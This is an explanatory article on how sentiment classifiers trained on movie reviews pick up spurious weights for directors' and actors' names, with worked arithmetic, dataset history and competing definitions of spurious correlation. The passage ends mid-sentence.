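# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in sentiment classifiers: director names in movie reviews

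## Movie-review sentiment classification and its datasets

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. An invented movie review might read, "The new Spielberg is long, and I kept checking my watch." A human reader would see a complaint, but a classifier trained on movie reviews may well label it positive, because most of the training reviews that mention the director Steven Spielberg praise the film, and no other word in the sentence is strong enough evidence of a negative opinion to outweigh his name. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes the same failure in a hypothetical case where Spielberg makes a bad film and the classifier labels its reviews positive because they contain the word "Spielberg".

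Movie reviews became standard material for this task because reviewers usually attach a rating, which researchers can turn into a label without reading the review. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, did this with reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and compared machine learning with simple lists of opinion words. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blog post that reran the comparison on a slightly corrected copy of the data, got 56 and 65 percent accuracy from lists that two graduate students had drawn up, where guessing gives about 50. A list of fourteen items chosen with the help of word counts reached 70 percent. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of as opinion words. In the same rerun, labeling reviews positive if they had more than 730 tokens (words and punctuation marks) gave 54 percent accuracy. Counting can find patterns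 that people miss, but it doesn't show which of them have to do with opinion.

### Two kinds of classifier

Studies of names in movie reviews mostly work with two kinds of model. Logistic regression on word counts is the simpler one. It reduces a review to a list of numbers $x$, one for each word in the vocabulary, recording how often the word occurs and discarding the order. Each word $w$ also has a weight $\theta_w$, a number that the classifier adds to its score each time the word appears. Wang and Culotta write the model as

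$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle x,\theta\rangle}}, \qquad \langle x,\theta\rangle=\sum_w x_w\,\theta_w .$$

The sum is the score, which the logistic function converts into the probability that the review is positive. If that probability is above one half, the classifier outputs "positive".

Suppose training has produced these invented weights for the words in the invented review: +1.3 for "spielberg", −0.4 for "long", −0.2 for "watch" and zero for every other word. The score is 0.7, the probability is 0.67, and the classifier outputs "positive". Without the name, the score drops to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so the output becomes "negative". If the name stays but the review also contains "boring", with a weight of −1.5, the score is −0.8 and the output is again "negative". A name with a moderate weight can therefore decide the output when the genuine words, those that themselves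 help to make a review positive or negative, are few or weak, but it does not outweigh a strongly negative word such as "boring". Genuine words are more easily few or weak in one sentence than in a review of several paragraphs, so the length of the texts in a dataset matters.

The other kind of model is a fine-tuned transformer, a neural network that has learned from a large body of general text and is then trained further on labelled reviews. BERT and GPT-2, two language models from the late 2010s, are the usual choices. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) describes the parts of GPT-2 in a study of actors' names. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads copy information from one token's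 position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its result to the existing vector at that position. Eshuijs and colleagues then compare the scores that the final vector at the last position gives to two possible next tokens, "A" for negative and "B" for positive.

Attention heads move information between words, so a transformer can treat "boring" and "never boring" differently, which single-word counts cannot do. But nobody can look up a single weight for "Spielberg" in a transformer, because any effect the name has on the prediction passes through many components.

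### Training, testing and shortcuts

Both kinds of model get their numbers in the same way. For each training review, a loss function measures how badly the prediction misses the label. The usual choice for logistic regression, as in Stanford's *Logistic Regression*, a set of textbook slides, is cross-entropy, which for a single review is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With the made-up weights above, the complaint about the long Spielberg film has a loss of 1.10. Without the name in the text it would have a loss of 0.44. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring down the average over all $n$ reviews:

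$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of review $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The weakness of this method, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, is that the formula does not distinguish a word that expresses an opinion from a word that merely appears alongside one. If giving "Spielberg" a nonzero weight lowers the average loss, training will tend to do so.

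Grunenwald and colleagues go further and write that a model trained like this exploits all the correlations in its data. That is too strong. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked at a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found a word pattern that raised the odds of one label about tenfold in the data. Their tests gave no sign that either BERT or its close relative RoBERTa used it. Two terms keep the data and the model apart. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a dataset between a feature and the label that does not come from the feature's meaning. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model actually uses to predict. A table of word counts can establish that "Spielberg" goes with positive labels; only an experiment on a model, or a look at its weights, can establish a shortcut. (Where the line runs between a spurious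 link and a meaningful one is itself in dispute, since a director's record is some evidence about the next film.)

Testing usually doesn't expose the problem, because the test reviews contain the same accidental correlation as the training reviews. Suppose 400 reviews in a collection mention Spielberg and 300 of those are positive. If the collection is split at random into a training half and a test half, each half will have about 200 mentions, about 150 of them positive. A classifier that raises its score at every "Spielberg" will be right more often than wrong on the test mentions, and its accuracy will look fine. Test data drawn in the same way as the training data are in-distribution; test data drawn differently, for instance from a year in which Spielberg's films did badly, are out-of-distribution. The correlation stops helping the classifier only on out-of-distribution data.

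As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear in any corner, because it had learned position rather than shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have fitted the training pictures equally well, so no test with the same layout could have shown which one the network had learned.

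This article grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is old, and cite earlier work on dataset bias and the "Clever Hans effect". They also mention "unintended cue learning", the term used in animal psychology, and give the example of rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For a sentiment classifier, the rule would be something like "add to the score if the review names Spielberg".

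### Two datasets that papers call "IMDb"

How much a test can reveal about names depends on how the dataset's makers divided the reviews. Two quite different collections are called "IMDb" in the literature, one of which did not come from IMDb, so it is easy to confuse them.

Wang and Culotta list their movie data as "IMDB movie reviews" and credit it to Pang and Lee's *Seeing stars* (2005). But Pang and Lee downloaded those texts from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews. The data consists of 10,662 "snippets", striking extracts that are usually one sentence long. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* gives the same origin and counts 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences. According to the original README, reproduced in *Movie Review Data*, a snippet is labeled positive if Rotten Tomatoes marked the whole review "fresh" and negative if it marked the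 review "rotten". The best-known example of a sentiment weight on Spielberg's name is therefore based on short extracts from critics' reviews rather than on reviews by IMDb users.

A sentence that merely reports who directed the film inherits the label of the whole review, and the name may then be the only word in it with any link to that label. Wang and Culotta checked 500 inherited labels by hand in a dataset of Kindle reviews and found 484 correct. However, they had kept only sentences with a sentiment keyword, and Pang and Lee's snippets are not guaranteed to contain one. The snippets were released in two files, one positive and one negative, with one snippet per line and no division into training and test data. Users have to make their own split, and a random split can put two sentences about the same film in different sets.

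Pang and Lee wanted to use the snippets to train a classifier that could estimate what share of the sentences in a longer review were positive. As Skeptric notes, the collection later became the basis of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is part of the widely used GLUE benchmark.

The other dataset called "IMDb", Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, does come from the site. It has 25,000 full reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive and half negative. Maas, Daly and colleagues built it for *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). They left out lukewarm reviews, so negative reviews have a score of 4 or less out of 10 and positive ones 7 or more. Their linear classifier on plain word counts labelled about 88 percent of the test reviews correctly. Ravuru and Srivastava report 92 percent for BERT on IMDb reviews, a gain of only about four points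 from a much more elaborate model. Eshuijs and colleagues also started from this dataset, but they inserted actors' names into the reviews as shortcuts and controlled how the names were linked to the label. Their results are therefore evidence about how a model handles such a link, but cannot show how often real names have one.

(The label stretches further still. Grunenwald and colleagues have an "IMDB Genres" dataset and cite Maas and colleagues for it, but it holds plot descriptions that a model must sort into thrillers and romances. An "IMDB" result from that experiment is not a result about sentiment.)

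Maas and colleagues designed their collection to avoid a flaw in an older benchmark of 2,000 movie reviews. In the older set, 1,299 reviews shared their film with at least one other review, and of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 had reviews of only one polarity. With the standard random splits, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could therefore score well by learning which label went with a character's name or a plot term.

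The remedy was to include no more than 30 reviews of any film in the whole collection and to use different films for the training and test data, as the dataset's README, available as Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, confirms. The README claims that memorising "movie-unique terms" therefore brings no significant gain, which is true for such terms. If a title or a hero's name occurs only in the reviews of one training film, the weight a classifier learns for it has no effect on the test set.

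Directors' names recur across films. Spielberg has made dozens of films, and the split does not keep them together, so reviews of one can be in the training data and reviews of another in the test data. The cap of 30 reviews applies to each film, so a director with ten films in the collection could appear in 300 reviews. The same is true of actors. If critics and audiences tend to like a person's films, that pattern holds in both the training and test data, and a classifier that learns it scores better on the test. Maas and colleagues wrote that their design focuses attention on "genuine sentiment features", but it does not exclude names that recur across films.

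Early results suggested that names carry this kind of signal in unaltered reviews. *Towards a science of human stories (2017)* trained a naive Bayes classifier, another simple model that combines evidence word by word, on a tenth of a set of movie reviews. Many of the words it used most heavily, including actors' names, were peculiar to the training reviews. The names may have helped because they recurred across films or because they identified single films, and a test on films absent from the training data would show which. Pang and Lee found more direct evidence in 2005, in a separate collection of full reviews by four critics. They searched for frequent words that fell at least half the time into a single rating class. For one critic, the list included "jennifer", in the second-highest of four classes. The name belonged to "a wide variety of Jennifers", so putting different films in the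 training and test data would not have removed the correlation.

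## How a director's name acquires a sentiment weight

The weights in a linear sentiment classifier depend on how many positive and negative training reviews contain each word, so a director's name can acquire a weight that leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose a training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and 16 of the positive reviews and 4 of the negative ones mention a certain director.

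### From counts to a weight

Naive Bayes takes the shortest route. It compares how often a word occurs in positive reviews with how often it occurs in negative ones, and the weight is the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\theta_{\text{name}}=\ln\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{negative})}=\ln\frac{16/1000}{4/1000}=\ln 4\approx 1.39.$$

Because the two classes are the same size, their sizes cancel and the weight depends only on the ratio of 16 to 4. In a collection with 3,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, the same counts would give a weight of just 0.29, since 80 percent positive is hardly more than the 75 percent expected by chance.

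A new review of this director's latest film contains the director's name and only one other word with any weight, "dull", at −1.0. The score is 0.39, which the logistic function converts to a 60 percent chance of positive, so the classifier outputs "positive". Without the name, the score would be −1.0 and the chance 27 percent.

Naive Bayes computes each word's weight independently, so it can count the same evidence twice when a director's first and last names appear together. If "steven" and "spielberg" occurred in exactly the same 20 reviews, and 80 percent of those reviews were positive, each word would get a weight of 1.39. Together they would add 2.77 to the score and give a 94 percent chance of positive instead of 80 percent.

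### What logistic regression does with the same counts

Logistic regression avoids the double counting because it fits all the weights together. Training starts with every weight at zero, and the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, gives the direction of each step. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that review $i$ is positive. If each review mentions the name at most once, the gradient of the total loss with respect to the name's weight is

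$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{name}}}=\sum_{i\,:\,\text{name in review } i}(p_i-y_i).$$

Only reviews that contain the name contribute their errors to the sum. Before the first step every $p_i$ is 0.5, so the predicted probabilities for the 20 reviews add up to 10, while 16 of the reviews are actually positive. The gradient is therefore −6, and the weight goes up. Without regularisation (an added penalty on large weights), the weight stops changing when the predicted probabilities for those 20 reviews add up to 16, because the gradient is then zero.

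The weight needed for that depends on the other words. If they are all neutral, each of the 20 reviews needs a probability of 0.8, and the weight that produces it is again ln 4, or 1.39. If the other words already put the 16 positive reviews at 0.9 and the 4 negative ones at 0.1, the predictions add up to 14.8, which is 1.2 short, and a weight of 0.78 closes the gap with the other weights held fixed. If the other words put the positive reviews at 0.95 and the negative ones at 0.2, the sum is exactly 16. The name then gets no weight despite the same 16 to 4 split, because it gains weight only when the other words leave the sum too high or too low.

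In real training, the other weights change too, and words that occur together split the weight that one of them would get alone. If "steven" and "spielberg" appeared in the same 20 reviews, their gradients would be identical at every step, so each would end up with half of 1.39.

The stopping rule applies only to the sum of the errors over the 20 reviews, so training can stop while the classifier still gets the four negative reviews wrong. If the rest of the text in each review is neutral, the classifier scores all four at 0.8 and misclassifies them. Their errors of 0.8 each add up to 3.2, and the sixteen errors of 0.2 on the positive reviews add up to 3.2 in the other direction, so the total is zero and training stops.

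### Rare names and regularisation

Some names occur in only a few reviews. If a director's name appears in three, all of them positive, neither method produces a finite weight. Naive Bayes has to divide by zero. Logistic regression has to predict three probabilities that add up to 3, which is impossible with a finite weight, so the weight grows for as long as training runs.

The usual repair for naive Bayes is to add one to every count. For logistic regression it is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training then stops a little early, when the remaining gap between true and predicted positives is proportional to the weight itself:

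$$\sum_{i\,:\,\text{name in review } i}(y_i-p_i)=c\,\theta_{\text{name}}.$$

The constant $c$ is the strength of the penalty. With $c=1$, balanced classes and neutral surroundings, three invented names come out like this:

| Mentions (positive) | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes, one added to each count | Logistic regression with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (3) | infinite | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| 20 (16) | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
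| 200 (160) | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 |

Adding one to each count still gives the name with three mentions the largest weight of the three. The penalty puts the names in a more sensible order, because every further mention adds to only the left side of the equation. But it protects only mildly against spurious weights. Three reviews are enough for a weight of 0.88, and the name with 20 mentions still turns the "dull" review barely positive (a score of 0.08, or 52 percent).

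*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this effect. Its analysis covers linear classifiers fitted to the internal vectors of neural networks, but the algebra also holds for word counts. If the data are rescaled so that every direction has the same variance, the penalty on direction $j$ becomes $v_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $v_j$ is the rescaled weight and $\lambda_j$ the original variance. The penalty is therefore larger for directions with little variance. A word that occurs in 20 of 10,662 snippets has a variance of about 0.002, against 0.085 for a word that occurs in 1,000 of them. Holstege and colleagues worry about spurious features with large variance, which the penalty favours. A director's name usually has little variance, so regularisation restricts its weight more than the weight of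 "bad".

In their experiment with artificial data, a spurious feature agreed with the label in 90 percent of 1,000 training points, and many other columns were pure noise. The fitted classifier relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to fit the points where that feature disagreed with the label. The same can happen with reviews. Each of the four negative reviews of our director probably contains a few words that occur almost nowhere else, and training can fit those reviews by giving the rare words negative weights. The four reviews then no longer hold down the name's weight, which can rise above 1.39.

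### Spielberg and Seagal in the snippets

The best-known real weights are in the opening figure of Wang and Culotta's paper, which shows eight words with large weights from a logistic regression fitted to Pang and Lee's snippets. The positive words are "enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg". The negative words are "boring", "failure", "heavy" and "seagal". The last refers to Steven Seagal, an actor who mostly made martial-arts films, and it has a more negative weight than "failure".

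Wang and Culotta limited the rest of their study to the 366 words with a weight of at least 1.0 in either direction, including "spielberg". A weight of 1.0 multiplies the odds of a positive label (the probability of positive divided by the probability of negative) by about 2.7. Some of the spurious positive words appeared in only about 20 positive sentences, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and a few negative ones, so the invented director is similar to the real cases.

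Wang and Culotta do not explain why an actor's name should outweigh "failure", but the gradient suggests an answer. The word "failure" also appears in praise, since a good film can be about failure, and when it does express contempt, the sentence often contains other harsh words that share the error. A snippet about a Seagal film may contain little else that helps the classifier. "Steven" doesn't help either, since it appears in praise for Spielberg as well as in bad reviews of Seagal, so the classifier probably has to rely on the surnames to tell them apart.

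Wang and Culotta chose the eight words to illustrate a problem. The words show that a classifier trained on natural, unaltered snippets can give a director's name a strong weight, but eight are too few to tell how many directors' names have one. A large weight on a rare word also affects few predictions, even if it affects those badly.

### Where the co-occurrence comes from

The quality of a director's films partly explains the weight, but a name is counted only if a critic writes it down, and critics have more reason to name Spielberg than an unknown director in a one-sentence verdict. Fame determines whether a name occurs often enough to get a stable weight, and the quality of the films mostly determines its sign. Fame also brings mentions in reviews of other directors' films. If a critic writes that a newcomer's adventure film has the warmth of early Spielberg, the classifier adds that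 sentence to the positive count for "spielberg". If another critic complains that the film is no match for Spielberg, the sentence goes into the negative count. Single-word counts cannot separate these comparisons from reviews of Spielberg's own films.

Leaving out lukewarm reviews, as Maas and colleagues did, can also make opinion of a director look more decided than it is. Suppose a director has 30 enthusiastic reviews, 60 lukewarm ones and 10 hostile ones. Most are lukewarm, but three quarters of the mentions left after filtering are positive.

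Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turn this kind of selection into a small mathematical model. In an imaginary unbiased collection, a word occurs equally often with both labels. A person draws examples from it one at a time. Whenever the word occurs with a negative label, the person throws the example away with probability $r$ and draws again. All the positive examples with the word survive, but only a share $1-r$ of the negative ones, so among the examples that contain the word the proportion of positives becomes

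$$p=\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This is one half when $r=0$ and approaches 1 as $r$ approaches 1. To produce the invented director's 16 positive and 4 negative mentions, the person would have to discard three quarters of the negative ones ($r=0.75$), keeping 4 of 16. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of the outcome, whatever the cause, and don't suppose that people really collect data this way.

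### Why larger datasets contain more correlated words

One might hope that more data would wash such a bias out. In this model it does the reverse. Collecting more reviews by the same biased procedure leaves the expected proportion at $1/(2-r)$ and only makes the estimate more precise, so smaller and smaller biases become detectable. Gardner and colleagues measure this with a standard test. If $n$ examples contain the word and a proportion $\hat p$ of them are positive, the statistic is

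$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the proportion expected without bias, one half for two balanced classes. Solving for the smallest proportion that passes a given threshold $z^*$ gives

$$\hat p=\frac12+\frac{z^*}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The bar comes down towards one half as $n$ grows.

For 16 positives out of 20, $z$ is 2.68, which would pass a test at the 1 percent level if the director's name were the only word tested. But testing a whole vocabulary at that level produces many false alarms, so Gardner and colleagues divide the 1 percent by the number of words, 28,000 in their main example. By my calculation, their rule puts the threshold for $z$ near 4.96.

 

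A name with only 20 mentions cannot reach the threshold, because its score would be just 4.47 even if all 20 were in positive reviews. A name with 80 percent of its mentions in positive reviews passes once it has 69 mentions. A word with only 55 percent in positive reviews needs about 2,460.

If the collection grows tenfold and the invented director's name appears 200 times, 160 of them in positive reviews, $z$ rises from 2.68 to 8.49, but the naive Bayes weight stays at 1.39. A rare name can therefore have a large weight long before its association with sentiment is statistically significant, and a very common word can have a significant association with a weight close to zero.

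Gardner and colleagues also checked the prediction about size on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. A random sample of 24 percent of its training data had far fewer significant words than the full set. However, the test does not distinguish a name from a word that expresses sentiment, such as "boring", because Gardner and colleagues count every single-word correlation as spurious, a claim discussed in the next section.

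There is mixed evidence that models use the words that pass this test. Gardner and colleagues gave a transformer trained on SNLI inputs of one word each, and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label with the 50 lowest. The high group raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the label. They admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the effect may be smaller in a full text. Ravuru and Srivastava found almost no effect in sentiment data. They tested BERT on features that multiplied the odds of a label about fivefold, a little more than the invented director's name does. Five features from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and eight from IMDb reviews were common enough to test. Editing them out while keeping the sentiment changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. But they describe these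 features as sentiment words, and a review that loses one word of praise usually has others. A short snippet may contain a director's name and no words of praise, so the result is weak evidence about directors' names.

### Why neural networks favour easily extracted features

Prediction errors drive the training of neural networks too, but networks can extract some features more easily than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In their experiments, a shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one the network should use. The name "Spielberg" fits that description well. It looks the same in every review, whereas the opinion in "not without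 its charms" depends on how several words combine.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this preference famous with their experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In some of their data, one feature could separate the classes with a single straight cut, while several others each needed multiple cuts. Any one of these features was enough to predict the label perfectly. They trained networks of several designs and then scrambled the features at test time. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect.

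They repeated this with pictures, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Each picture paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, a 0 with a car for one class and a 1 with a truck for the other. The predictions depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change them. Larger networks, regularisation and combining several networks did not help. However, the paper also reports that the top-ranking components of what networks learn do generally capture the photograph, so "ignores the harder feature" may be too strong.

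Shah and colleagues observed the preference, and LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that it arises in a small two-layer network. In their setting, the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. Negation works roughly this way. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative, so if all four are equally common, neither the presence of "not" nor the choice of adjective predicts the label by itself. A third input, the spurious one, usually agrees with the label and doesn't need to be combined with another.

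The network learns the spurious input first, and that input's weight grows exponentially. This shrinks the errors on the majority group, the examples where the spurious input points to the right label. Those errors also drove the learning of the true combination, so that learning slows down. In logistic regression, the same arithmetic works the other way, with the real signal reducing the error first and leaving little for the shortcut. As the minority group's share of the data approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the majority group and zero on the minority group.

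A director with four bad reviews out of 20 is well short of that extreme. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a minority share that stays constant, but it is more encouraging. It suggests that the network eventually learns the true combination but also keeps the spurious feature. Such a classifier would correctly classify most clearly negative reviews of Spielberg films but still lean positive on ambiguous ones.

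The strength of the preference depends on the model and its training. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with multi-layer perceptrons on artificial bit strings. A feature's value depended on whether a hidden half of its bits contained an odd number of ones, so features with more bits were harder to learn. In one experiment, five easy features each matched the label 60 percent of the time and one harder feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network generally failed to use the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse. Across the experiments, transformers handled noisy features better than perceptrons did but complex features worse.

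The training algorithm matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features at a more even pace, on images of digits with an added spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but gradient descent did better when it was faint, because gradient descent favors the dominant feature, which was then the digit.

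Pre-training changes which features are easy for a model to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises an earlier finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned language model depends on how extractable it was after pre-training and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. BERT's pre-training text already contains a great deal of praise and complaint. For such a model, the opinion in a sentence may be almost as easy to extract as the director's name, which would fit the small effects that Ravuru and Srivastava measured.

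The amount of labelled data enters through a trade-off that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express as a cost in bits. A network that trains on $N$ examples behaves roughly as if it chose the rule $p$ with the lowest total of

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the shortest description of the rule and $D(p)$ is the average cost per example of its wrong or uncertain predictions. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. As $N$ grows, a more accurate rule repays its extra length. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label. Networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to the shape of the digit when there were more. Over many variants of the task, the predicted and the actual switching points had a correlation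 of 0.976.

In some versions, the images also carried small watermarks, which predicted the label very well but came in many arbitrary patterns that the network had to memorise one by one. With enough data, the networks switched again, from shape to the watermarks. Directors' names also have to be memorised one by one, since learning one name doesn't help with the next. If the analogy holds, a classifier trained on more reviews could first come to depend less on a few crude words and then, with still more reviews, learn hundreds of names, each for a small gain. Marty and colleagues tested only images, and their theory assumes that each rule uses a single kind of feature, whereas a sentiment classifier can use names and opinion words together.

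## When a correlation between a name and a label counts as spurious

A classifier learns a positive weight for "spielberg" the same way it learns a negative one for "boring", and nothing in the word counts shows that either is a mistake. Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if coincidence or a third factor explains it, rather than one thing causing the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it would fail on new data (44 percent of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36 percent), did harm (28 percent) or was one that a human would not use (18 percent). Some papers gave several reasons.

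The definitions proposed for text classifiers disagree about quite ordinary words. "Spielberg", "not" and "brilliant" are enough to show where.

### Asking whether the word decides the label

Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. They connect this to how likely the label would be to change if another word replaced it. The link between "brilliant" and a positive label is genuine, since changing "a brilliant film" to "a dull film" reverses the label. A link between "Spielberg" and a label is spurious, since a complaint about his film is still a complaint if another director's name replaces his.

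The word "not" fits this kind of definition badly because whether it makes a phrase positive or negative depends on the next word, as in "not good", and Wang and Culotta wanted a single judgment for each word. Their two annotators agreed on about 96 percent of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. This is good evidence that people share the intuition, at least for words with large weights, which were the only candidates, but it doesn't explain the intuition. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) find definitions of this kind appealing but somewhat subjective, because a word like "amazing" has a real connection to sentiment and still misleads a classifier when the writer is sarcastic.

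### Counting every single-word correlation as spurious

Gardner and colleagues remove the subjectivity by removing the distinction. In a language-understanding task, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, that means

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for every word } x_i .$$

All three words, including "brilliant", are then spurious if they occur more often with one label. Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing". A competent speaker knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. If "amazing" occurs mostly in praise, that reflects how reviewers write, and a classifier can exploit the pattern without understanding any sentence. According to *CausalSent* (2025), for example, IMDb reviews that contain "love" have an 18.4 percent higher chance of being positive, but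 a classifier that relies too heavily on the word is likely to misread the reviews where the pattern doesn't hold.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a similarly wide definition, in which any attribute that shifts the probability of a label counts as a "spurious correlation or data artifact". They then test separately which of these attributes a model relies on. The wide definition makes sense for a first search through a dataset, but it groups a director's name like "Spielberg" with a word that expresses sentiment, like "brilliant".

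Gardner and colleagues want datasets that test understanding, and they concede that "amazing" is a useful feature if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Even for testing understanding, it is hard to decide how much to balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a toy training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no word on its own predicts the label, as the condition requires. A classifier can still memorise that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. The pairs therefore need balancing too, and then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a classifier has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether stopping at some shorter length would be useful.

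### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance* to compare this criterion with the causal one. Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Eisenstein's subjects are pizza and sushi, but directors and actors work just as well, as in "The Spielberg film was delightful" and "The Seagal film wasn't funny". By construction, the label depends only on the verb and the adjective.

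The grammar first chooses a subject and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Seagal | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

A share $(1+\alpha)/2$ of the Spielberg sentences is therefore positive. With $\alpha=0.6$, this is 80 percent, the same as the 16 out of 20 reviews of the invented director. But replacing "Spielberg" with "Seagal" in a finished sentence doesn't change its label, so the name is correlated with the label but has no effect on it.

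Next, the grammar generates the wording. A positive sentence gets a plain verb and a word of praise with probability $\beta_+$, and otherwise a negated verb and a word of criticism ("wasn't dull"). A negative sentence gets a plain verb and a word of criticism with probability $\beta_-$, and otherwise a negated verb and a word of praise ("wasn't delightful"). If both probabilities are one half, half of the sentences with a negation are positive, and so are half of those with "delightful". Neither the negation nor "delightful" is then correlated with the label, although removing the negation or replacing the adjective with its opposite flips the label.

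Suppose, more realistically, that $\beta_+=0.95$ and $\beta_-=0.8$. Negation then occurs in 5 percent of the positive sentences and 20 percent of the negative ones, so 80 percent of the sentences with a negation are negative. "Spielberg" is equally strongly correlated with the positive label. The counts for the two words look alike, even though negation reverses the meaning of a sentence and "Spielberg" contributes nothing to the opinion.

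Gardner and colleagues' condition holds for every word in this grammar only if $\alpha=0$ and both $\beta$s are exactly one half, and Eisenstein expects such a balance to be extremely rare in any larger grammar. The correlations worth removing involve words that predict the label even though changing those words would not change the label. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task. Eisenstein gives the example of a film's cast, where swapping the actors should not change a review's sentiment even if cast and sentiment are correlated.

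There is also a practical reason to treat names differently from adjectives. Frequencies change between collections more easily than meanings do. A run of bad films could make $\alpha$ negative, but "delightful" would have to change its meaning to become an insult. The strength of a genuine sentiment word can vary too. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that "boring" might count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They don't call that correlation spurious, because the word is directly connected to the label in both cases.

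### Necessary and sufficient words

Eisenstein's comparison does not distinguish "not" from an adjective, since both affect the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) does distinguish them, starting with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The words in a review have a common cause $C$, which He (2022) takes to be the review writer in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk on the same work. For a name such as "Titanic", one arrow runs from $C$ to the name and another from $C$ to the sentiment. No arrow connects the name to the sentiment, but the two are correlated because famous films tend to get good reviews. For "not", one arrow runs from $C$ to the word and another from the word to the sentiment. In the graph, changing the name therefore affects nothing else, while changing "not" may change the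 sentiment.

Two probabilities measure this difference. The probability of necessity takes a text with the word $x_i$ and the label $y$, and gives the chance that the label would change if another word replaced $x_i$:

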